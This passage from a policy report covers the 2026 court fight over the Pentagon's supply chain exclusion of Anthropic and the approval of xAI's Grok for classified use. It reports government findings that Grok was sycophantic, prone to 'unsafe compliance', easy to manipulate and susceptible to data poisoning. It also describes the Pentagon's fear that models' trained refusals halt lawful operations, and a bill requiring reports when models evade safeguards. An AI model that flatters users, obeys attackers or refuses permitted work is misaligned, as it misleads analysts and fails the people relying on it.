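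The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, and issued stop-work orders to the company. The Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks for all the department's users, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude until it received further guidance.

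Many agencies cited the president's order as their reason for removing Claude, so these removals are not independent judgements that it was unsafe. Not every agency acted. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board or the National Endowment for the Arts had taken part.

### Effects on contractors

Contractors had to work out which orders applied to them. On its face, Hegseth's post would have made an aircraft manufacturer choose between its military work and using Claude to answer customers' emails. The law firm Venable wrote in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) that the legal basis was unclear, but advised companies doing business with Anthropic to follow developments closely. The government later conceded that no statute supported such a broad ban, but Hegseth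 had not withdrawn it as of August.

The formal notice was narrower and applied to Pentagon purchases under the Section 3252 rules, according to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, though it covered Anthropic's other products as well as Claude. Outlook Business reported that contractors also had to certify that they were not using Claude on Pentagon projects.

The exclusion also hurt business outside defence work. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and fears about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze, and that some might have to re-engineer products containing work Claude had helped produce.

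For a lawsuit in which it had to show harm, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. The government pointed to Anthropic's revenue growth that spring, but the district court gave this little weight because the growth came after it had suspended the measures on 26 March.

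From April, after the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the separate Section 4713 determination, contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon work but could use it on other work. Other agencies could also use it, and many did, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

On 5 June Trump issued a national security memorandum that could affect other vendors in the same way. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says the memorandum directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. The Arms Control Association sees it as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic.

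## Two courts on whether Anthropic is a supply chain risk

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth excluded Anthropic from Pentagon purchases under two statutes, relying mainly on Emil Michael's memorandum for both. Anthropic had to challenge the exclusions in different courts. On 9 March it sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California over Section 3252 and petitioned the D.C. Circuit over Section 4713. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August, and a divided D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Because the rulings concern different laws, the exclusion is for now unlawful under Section 3252 but lawful under Section 4713.

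### What the two statutes cover

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 in 2010. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Congress worried that suppliers in a global technology industry could slip counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, says that law is rarely used.

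The wording below comes from Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may exclude a supplier | The secretary of defense | The head of a federal agency |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | The same, plus "extract data", with "otherwise manipulate" in place of "otherwise subvert" |
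| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system's function, use or operation | The same, with "otherwise manipulate" in place of "otherwise degrade" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products and the information on them |
| Findings required in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings, and the class of purchases affected |
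| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires no hearing beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, or as soon as practicable afterwards if national security urgently requires immediate action |
| Where the supplier may sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed its petition in five days.

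Both definitions list sabotage and malicious tampering, then add a broader phrase beginning with "or otherwise". Much of the litigation was about how far that phrase reaches. Section 3252 uses the words "adversary" and "subvert", while the other definition uses "any person" and "manipulate". "Subvert" suggests hostility, but "manipulate" can be neutral, as when a pilot manipulates the controls. An American supplier on good terms with the government can also say that it is not an "adversary", but it can hardly deny being "any person". Anthropic therefore had an easier case under Section 3252.

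### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin decided the case on summary judgment, which courts use when the parties do not dispute the facts that matter. She had already suspended the measures in March, before the Pentagon filed the record of its decision.

Lin rejected Michael's argument that restrictive contract terms met the definition in Section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The government's lawyers replied that such a hostile company might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found that they had not explained why a company that openly insisted on a contract term would secretly poison a model. Many technology vendors could hide an unwanted function in an update. Anthropic differed only in that it had questioned the Pentagon and publicly explained its refusal. If that were enough, she reasoned,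 a secretary could exclude any supplier he found too arrogant or too difficult to trust, and the requirement that an exclusion be "necessary" would mean nothing.

She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Section 3252 omits the procedural protections that contractors normally have when facing debarment, an ordinary ban from government work, and Congress required internal checks instead. The secretary must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were inadequate, but Hegseth had not done so. Michael had also done the risk assessment that Pentagon regulations assign to an intelligence official. The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more.

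She then concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. The Supreme Court had held in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) that an official may prefer an outcome before the formal decision, but the agency in that case spent six weeks reconsidering. Michael's memorandum came one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and the government changed its account of the danger during the lawsuit.

Lin's broadest holding was that the exclusion punished speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing without that motive.

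The government argued that contract negotiations are not protected speech. Lin held that the proper limits on military AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in a negotiation, and Anthropic had also defended its limits publicly. The government's stronger fallback argument was that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The government itself said that signing the contract would not have removed the danger. Also, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any distrust of the company until the dispute reached the press, although Anthropic had imposed the same limits for two years.

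This reasoning is more convincing for the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which attack Anthropic's rhetoric, than for the formal determination. Michael's memorandum lists the contract terms and the executive's question about an operation as well as the press statements, and he might have reached the same conclusion from the terms alone. But the government had to prove that he would have, and it had little evidence from before the public quarrel.

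Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates. Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond cancelling contracts. She added that Anthropic would win even if it did apply, because measures so broad could not be a response to the risk of secret tampering.

Lin ruled that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government branded it a danger and took away its right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days earlier, about the Pentagon's listing of Hesai as a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit held that officials must first notify an organization, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it respond at least in writing, unless there is a specific need for haste. Lin saw no reason to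 treat Anthropic differently. In a reply, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's belief that the company had access to running models.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had not taken final action that it could challenge under one of the statutes it cited. She also made clear that the Pentagon may use ordinary means to stop buying Claude. She refused the government's request to delay her injunction by seven days because the government had complied with her March order for five months without identifying any harm.

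### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Anthropic had already asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion during the litigation, and Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. Their refusal did not decide the case, but it kept Claude out of Pentagon work while Lin's injunction blocked the other measures.

The same judges heard argument on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Katsas also suggested setting aside both the insults and the fear of a remote kill switch. "They still have this concern, right? The model is unpredictable," he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's retreat from its kill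 switch claim had badly weakened its case in California, but Katsas's question suggested that the Pentagon could win in Washington without that claim.

After Lin's ruling, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two exclusions were "distinct agency actions", as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the Section 4713 exclusion.

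The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that Congress meant to guard against hostile states and other bad actors. It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA. Under these definitions, the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a supplier's motive is irrelevant.

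The argument against Claude is then that Anthropic shapes how the product works by training the model to decline certain tasks, and that a user whose task the model declines has been denied a function. This argument does not require anyone at Anthropic to intend harm to the user.

The majority found that Claude's past refusals of government requests and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation gave "ample support" to the Pentagon's conclusion. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted by Reuters in the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

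The constitutional claims failed too. On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. According to Anthropic's brief, however, the company received a notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. On free speech, the majority held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI.

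### Judge Henderson's dissent

Law&Crime reported that Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, had called the exclusion "spectacular overreach" at the May argument and said that "for the life of me" she could not see the evidence for it.

Her dissent deals only with the meaning of "supply chain risk", the issue on which she would have decided the case. In the passages CCIA quotes, she used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, together with the law's legislative history, and reached the opposite result. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow, while Congress, she wrote, was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

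She also argued that the majority's definition makes the word "risk" meaningless. If enforcing a limit on a product counts as manipulation, then a contractor that has set a limit, can enforce it and says it will do so poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product. Any supplier whose terms the Pentagon considers unreasonable would then qualify as a risk from the day it signed.

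The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition. This appears to be a mistake, since the quoted passages say the opposite and a judge with that view would have had little reason to dissent on the point.

### Where the courts part

The conflict comes partly from the statutes' different wording. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic is not an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system under Section 3252 and that it is a "person" who might "manipulate" one under Section 4713. But Lin also read the list in Section 3252 as a whole to describe covert attacks, and most of that list also appears in Section 4713.

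The text of Section 4713 gives some support to each side. Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one act, introducing an unwanted function. This supports the majority's reading, because Congress evidently knew how to require malice and did not do so for manipulation. On the other hand, "or otherwise" at the end of a list usually means more of the same kind, and the terms of a software licence do not obviously belong in a list that starts with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to other threats, but he accepts that such statements are not decisive.

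The courts also differed on deference. Lin agreed that she owed the government deference on national security, but she required an articulable basis for suspecting sabotage and found none. The majority said that the Pentagon's national security assessments called for "more deference". Deference is easier to justify on how a model will behave in combat than on what "manipulate" means, since judges can decide the meaning of a word as well as generals can. The majority could defer to the Pentagon's prediction only because it had first adopted a definition of "manipulate" that made the prediction relevant.

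The two rulings treat some of the same events differently. Lin saw the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an innocent problem that Anthropic had helped to fix, whereas the majority counted refusals of government requests as evidence that Claude might not do what its users need. Both descriptions are fair, because innocent refusals give little reason to distrust Anthropic but are still evidence about whether Claude will work.

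Lin and the majority also viewed the executive's question about the operation differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, but the majority thought the important fact was that the question had come up at all during a live operation.

On free speech, the two courts weighed different evidence. Lin had to judge the posts by Trump and Hegseth along with the formal exclusion, while the petition in Washington concerned only the action under Section 4713. The courts also described the speech differently. Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms, while the majority, when summarizing its holding, referred to the company's support for regulation. A refused contract term is easier to separate from a general opinion about regulation than from a public explanation of the refusal.

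The deepest disagreement is over whether a supplier can "deny" or "manipulate" a function by openly refusing to provide it. A company might, for example, sell a drone that will not fly near airports and say so in the manual. Henderson would say a buyer who needs to fly near airports should choose another drone. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could find the drone a supply chain risk and keep it out of its contractors' work as well.

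The majority's view is stronger in practice than the drone example suggests. A manual can describe a no-fly zone exactly, but nobody can list in advance every request that a trained model will refuse. Anthropic's principles therefore disclose the refusals only in outline, and a user who knows them may still be surprised in the middle of a task.

This argument applies to what Anthropic trains into Claude, but the dispute was about two limits in a contract. A contract clause cannot make the model refuse anything. Trained refusals and opacity are also not unique to Anthropic's models. Government lawyers told Lin's court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

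### Which exclusion is in force

| Measure of February and March 2026 | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| Exclusion under Section 3252 | Annulled by Lin |
| Exclusion under Section 4713 | In force, upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

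The Pentagon therefore excludes Anthropic as a supplier, and its contractors may not use Claude on Pentagon work. They may use it for other customers, and other agencies may buy it. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the panel delayed the effect of its September decision. The exclusion has applied since March, the judges declined to suspend it in April, and the delay does not lift it.

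On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit panel, or all of the court's active judges, to rehear the case. In the petition, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with precedent and with Lin's judgment.

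The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, since appeals courts turn down most such petitions. If Anthropic won a rehearing and then the case, no formal exclusion would remain, though the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude.

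In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. It is unclear from public reports whether the government has also appealed the August judgment. It would normally have had 60 days to do so.

### The industry's worry and the reply

Fifteen outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic, and one supported the Pentagon. Those backing Anthropic came from trade associations, 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Catholic theologians, among others.

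Technology companies are worried about their own products as well as Claude. CCIA argues that the D.C. Circuit has turned a defence against foreign espionage into a possible way to coerce companies in contract talks. Software companies routinely limit what customers may do with their products. If an openly stated limit can make a company a supply chain risk, the Pentagon can threaten to exclude the company whenever it dislikes a limit. The company must also consider that contractors would then have to remove its product. In the California case, trade associations had already told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without "findings or process".

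Such a threat can lead contractors to do more than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely. The Section 4713 exclusion does not require that, but a contractor may find it simpler than proving that no one used Claude on a Pentagon project.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wrote the brief on the Pentagon's side. Responding to Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that the words "national security" must not end judicial review and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor selling the military a system the military depends on while reserving control over lawful uses of that system. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court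 Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, likewise welcomed the D.C. Circuit's decision, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

Neither Lin nor Anthropic disputes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, so this reply does not fully answer the industry's point. The government needs to defend using a security statute against a company the Pentagon could simply have stopped paying. Its best defence is that Claude was supplied inside other companies' products, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not remove it. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules might deal with this, and cited one that generally bars contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to a debarred company. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may well include the ordinary version of Claude,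 and the Pentagon would first have had to find grounds for debarring Anthropic.

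## Grok: approved for classified use despite agency warnings

While the Pentagon was threatening to exclude Anthropic, it cleared a second company's model for classified work. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, runs inside his social network X. On 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum, a defence official confirmed that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses term that Anthropic was refusing.

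Reviewers in several agencies had already raised concerns about Grok. Only short passages of their assessments, quoted by reporters, are public. Most of the accounts come from unnamed people cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which appeared four days after the agreement became known. The one favourable result comes from an unnamed official cited in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

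| Who assessed Grok | When | Reported result | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office | Under the Biden administration | Declined to use it | Unnamed people, in The Wall Street Journal |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 2024 | Security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not raise | Unnamed people familiar with a classified review, in The Wall Street Journal |
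| General Services Administration (GSA), AI safety team | By September 2025 | Grok 4 acceptable within the team's guidelines | One unnamed official, in FedScoop |
| GSA, a team studying AI | By February 2026 | Safety failures that go beyond rare cases | A quoted passage and unnamed people, in The Wall Street Journal |
| The Pentagon's Responsible AI division | Before mid-February 2026 | Safety problems and doubts about government ethics standards | Unnamed people describing internal memos, in The Wall Street Journal |

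### What the reviewers objected to

The NSA, the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, compared several language models, and its conclusion about Grok deterred some Pentagon offices from using the model. Press accounts don't describe the concerns, so outsiders can't tell whether they were about the model, the system around it or the company, though Pentagon officials with the right clearance could read the review. By February 2026 the review was 15 months old and xAI had released newer models. These might have fixed a weakness in the 2024 model, but they would not necessarily resolve a concern about how the company handles data.

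The Pentagon's own AI office raised more specific objections, that Grok's training data was hard to trace, its safeguards were weak, and xAI had not done enough red teaming (attacking its own product to find faults). After the change of administration, the office still gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, when it also signed with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The GSA seems to have contradicted itself on Grok. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X. The agency's safety team then tried to reproduce the problem in Grok 3 and Grok 4, tested both for systematic bias, and passed its results to the chief data officer's staff, who decided that Grok 4 was usable. In September, the GSA (2025) announced an agreement offering Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents. But the later GSA report described failures that "reflect a broader tendency toward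 unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

The two results may be compatible. "Unguarded" presumably means that the testers ran Grok without extra filters or instructions, and a model can be safe enough with them but unsafe without them. The first team was also looking mainly for bias and for the cause of one scandal. The model may also have changed. The GSA's chief AI officer told FedScoop in 2025 that the agency approves "families" of models. This saves work but assumes that models in the same family behave alike, and two closely related DeepSeek models in *ForesightSafety Bench* behaved differently.

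Wilkins reports in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* that the GSA also thought Grok was too sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its user, and too easy to manipulate. If an analyst suspects that a convoy is carrying missiles, a sycophantic model tends to confirm the suspicion when the analyst needs to see the evidence against it.

People who had reviewed Grok for the government told The Wall Street Journal that in recent tests it was more susceptible to data poisoning than other models. They gave no figures and did not describe the attacks. If they meant poisoned training data, an attacker would have to act before xAI delivered the model. But Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a summary of a report in The Times, describes the GSA's worry as "biased data or outside meddling", which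 could include documents that Grok reads while working, and isolating the network would help less against that.

Matthew Johnson, who led the Pentagon's Responsible AI division, resigned in mid-February. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought. Johnson has not said so publicly. When the newspaper asked, he pointed to a farewell post in which he praised his team for coping with "impossible situations".

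### The replies, and the case for approving Grok

Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, called xAI "one of America's national champion frontier AI companies" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok. His statement did not address the reviewers' findings. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, said his agency had evaluated Grok rigorously and would "keep it on schedule", apparently a reference to the GSA's catalogue of approved contracts. Meanwhile, the agency kept Grok off its USAi site, although officials had added xAI's logo there as instructed.

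Musk and xAI did not respond to The Wall Street Journal, and FedScoop received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies" to an earlier inquiry. After Ed Forst, the head of the GSA, took his concerns to the White House, its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, called xAI. According to a second-hand summary by Particle.news, the company told her that it had a separate platform for the government and was working on safety fixes. This is its only substantive answer on record.

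A separate platform would avoid some of Grok's best-known failures. The antisemitic posts followed a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user types. The change added a line telling Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims, and xAI later removed that line. The Pentagon can write its own system prompt and leave out the image generator, which users used to make more than 23,000 sexual images of children, according to one estimate cited by Senator Elizabeth Warren. Hundreds of thousands of private conversations with Grok also appeared in Google searches, which could not happen with conversations on a classified network.

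Faults in the weights, however, may carry over to the government version. The Pentagon's AI chief later told a court that the military uses "derivatives" of xAI's commercial models, and a derivative keeps whatever its maker has not trained out of it. That could well include a tendency to comply with anyone who asks. Nobody has published a test of the government version.

The Pentagon had practical reasons to sign. Claude was the only model on its classified networks and might soon be gone, and neither Google nor OpenAI had yet agreed terms for classified work. Officials had also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. The Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse a lawful order, whereas the complaint about Grok was that it obeyed too readily. Musk himself once described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", according to Tech Policy Press. A commander would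 welcome that compliance as long as an attacker wasn't the one giving the instructions.

Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, doubted that Grok could replace Claude. "I do not believe they are peers in performance right now," he told The Wall Street Journal. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* accused the administration of putting loyalty to Musk before independent testing. A former defence employee lent some support to that accusation, telling NBC News that xAI was a late addition to the 2025 contracts and lacked the usual track record. But in February xAI was the only other leading developer ready to sign on the Pentagon's terms, which would explain the agreement without favouritism.

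### Senators' questions

In a speech at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, on 12 January, Hegseth promised leading AI models on "every unclassified and classified network" (WYSU, 2026) and said that Grok would go live in the department that month. On 9 February six Democratic senators asked him whether the Pentagon had compared Grok with other models, and whether X or SpaceX, which had just bought xAI, would be able to see what military users typed. Their letter (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026) requested an answer by 2 March, but xAI and the Pentagon reached their agreement a week before that date.

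In a letter of 15 March, Warren (2026) put ten questions to Hegseth and asked for answers by 30 March. She requested a copy of the agreement, the Pentagon's correspondence with xAI, the NSA and the GSA, and an account of how the Pentagon had dealt with each concern. She also asked whether it had put Grok through the formal testing it normally requires for equipment purchases, and how it would keep the model from contributing to mistaken targeting. Her account of the agency reviews relies on The Wall Street Journal, so it doesn't independently confirm that reporting.

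Neither side has published a reply from Hegseth. On 6 July Warren (2026) wrote to him again, about all eight companies with classified agreements. She complained of a "continued refusal" to give Congress answers. She also asked how xAI's February terms differed from the May terms, so the Pentagon had probably not sent her the agreement.

### From approval to use

An agreement that lets the Pentagon install a model does not show that anyone is using it. In mid-March, the Pentagon said it had "onboarded" Grok but was not yet using it in a classified setting, according to a TechCrunch report that Claw Times relays. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements.

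The best evidence that the military has used Grok came from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI over gas turbines that power a data centre in Mississippi, and the Justice Department intervened on the company's side. In a sworn statement in June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wrote that the military relies on a "Grok Gov Model" inside the Maven Smart System, its intelligence and targeting software. According to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), he said Grok had been used in recent attacks on Iran.

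Outlets differ on which system Stanley said enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Common Dreams reported that he credited Grok, while eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* and Spill reported that he credited Maven. Spill also noted that he gave no dates for Grok's part. The war began in late February, about two weeks before the Pentagon said that Grok was not yet in classified use. According to eWeek, Maven had previously run on Claude. If the 96 hours fell early in the war, Claude is more likely than Grok to have contributed.

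Press accounts of the filing also disagree about the number of alternatives. Gizmodo reported that the government counted Grok among three models able to support critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks, while The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* put the number at four. The government wanted to keep the turbines running, so it had a motive to stress its need for Grok. But Stanley made his statement under oath, and it is much firmer evidence than anything known about the reviews.

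Grok reached the unclassified GenAI.mil platform on 31 August, seven months later than Hegseth had promised. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Grok had cleared impact level 5. That grade applies to the cloud that holds the data, so it does not address the GSA's objections to the model's behavior. The launch opened Grok to about three million people, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). There are no public figures on its errors or misuse on the platform.

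### Whether the Pentagon has to act on another agency's findings

Neither the NSA nor the GSA could veto Grok. The official who authorizes a system decides whether its risks are acceptable, and can approve it despite another agency's critical review. The GSA has no say over military networks. The NSA has far more expertise in securing them, but its director answers to Hegseth.

Critics have argued that the government's general rules on AI restrict its use of Grok. Tech Policy Press published an advocate's argument that memos from the White House budget office require agencies to discontinue any AI system that fails the memos' standards or poses risks that cannot be reduced. An essay in Notice & Comment concludes that the government must suspend Grok until it has completed a full safety review. This argument is reasonable for civilian agencies, but the budget office's AI guidance generally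 exempts national security systems, which include classified networks. Even where the guidance applies, each agency judges for itself whether a model meets the standards.

### A common test by 2028

Congress has asked the Pentagon to build a single method for assessing models. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which also bans DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems, became law on 18 December 2025. Two of its sections set most of the relevant deadlines. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) covers assessing models, and U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers protecting AI systems from attack.

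| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Set up a team to oversee model assessment | 1 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Adopt a security policy for AI | 16 June 2026 (180 days after enactment) |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on its AI security practices | 31 August 2026 |
| 1533 | Name the organizations that will lead on each kind of AI use | 1 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
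| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems with it | 1 January 2028 |

The security policy has to cover jailbreaks, tampering with models, data leaks and hostile instructions hidden in a model's input. The assessment framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and requirements for documenting how a developer built its model. If the documentation requirements had existed in 2024, they would have addressed the complaint that nobody could trace Grok's training data.

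A system is "major" if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or the department's own administration, and its compromise would do serious harm. Systems still in research or testing do not count. Grok on GenAI.mil and Maven would probably both qualify. The Pentagon could therefore wait almost two years after the classified agreement to assess Grok under the common framework.

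Section 1533 also calls for procedures that let the Pentagon use other agencies' assessments to meet its own requirements. The Pentagon could then avoid repeating tests, but it would not have to act on a bad result. The procedures would not apply to the NSA's review, because the NSA is part of the department and they cover only outside agencies.

As chief digital and AI officer, Stanley leads the assessment team. His office awarded xAI's 2025 contract. He has also sworn in court that the military relies on Grok, so it would be awkward for his team to find the model unfit. Emil Michael was in a similar position when he assessed Anthropic while negotiating with it. The section gives the NSA no seat on the team, although Hegseth may add members.

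Section 6603 of the act requires the intelligence agencies to develop testing standards for common uses of AI, including safety and trustworthiness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). But Section 1521 sets time limits for the officials who authorize cloud software, which leaves a doubtful official less time to investigate. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act and find that many are meant to speed up adoption.

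### The Senate bill on models already in use

Testing a model before approval cannot catch faults that appear later. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed continuous reporting by AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), would require each company to disclose who has access to its models' weights and training, any theft or sabotage, and any time a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for. The company would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days of realizing that they matter. It would also have to certify every 90 days that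 its information was still accurate.

Of the bill's sponsors, Banks wants to stop foreign adversaries from stealing American technology, while Gillibrand warns of the Pentagon deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The bill addresses theft better than bad behaviour by a model, because a company can see who opens its own files but may be unable to see what its model does on a classified network, where the military holds the logs. If Grok misled an analyst there, xAI could report the failure only if the Pentagon told it first.

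## The models that replaced Claude

When President Trump ordered Claude out of the government on 27 February 2026, the Pentagon had no ready substitute on its classified networks. xAI had agreed terms for Grok only days earlier. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, turned to OpenAI. The two sides reached an agreement on the day of Trump's order. Google signed in April, and by May the Pentagon had classified agreements with eight firms. The vendors whose terms are known all accepted the all-lawful-uses term that Anthropic had refused, but some kept more control over their models than others.

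### OpenAI's agreement of February and March

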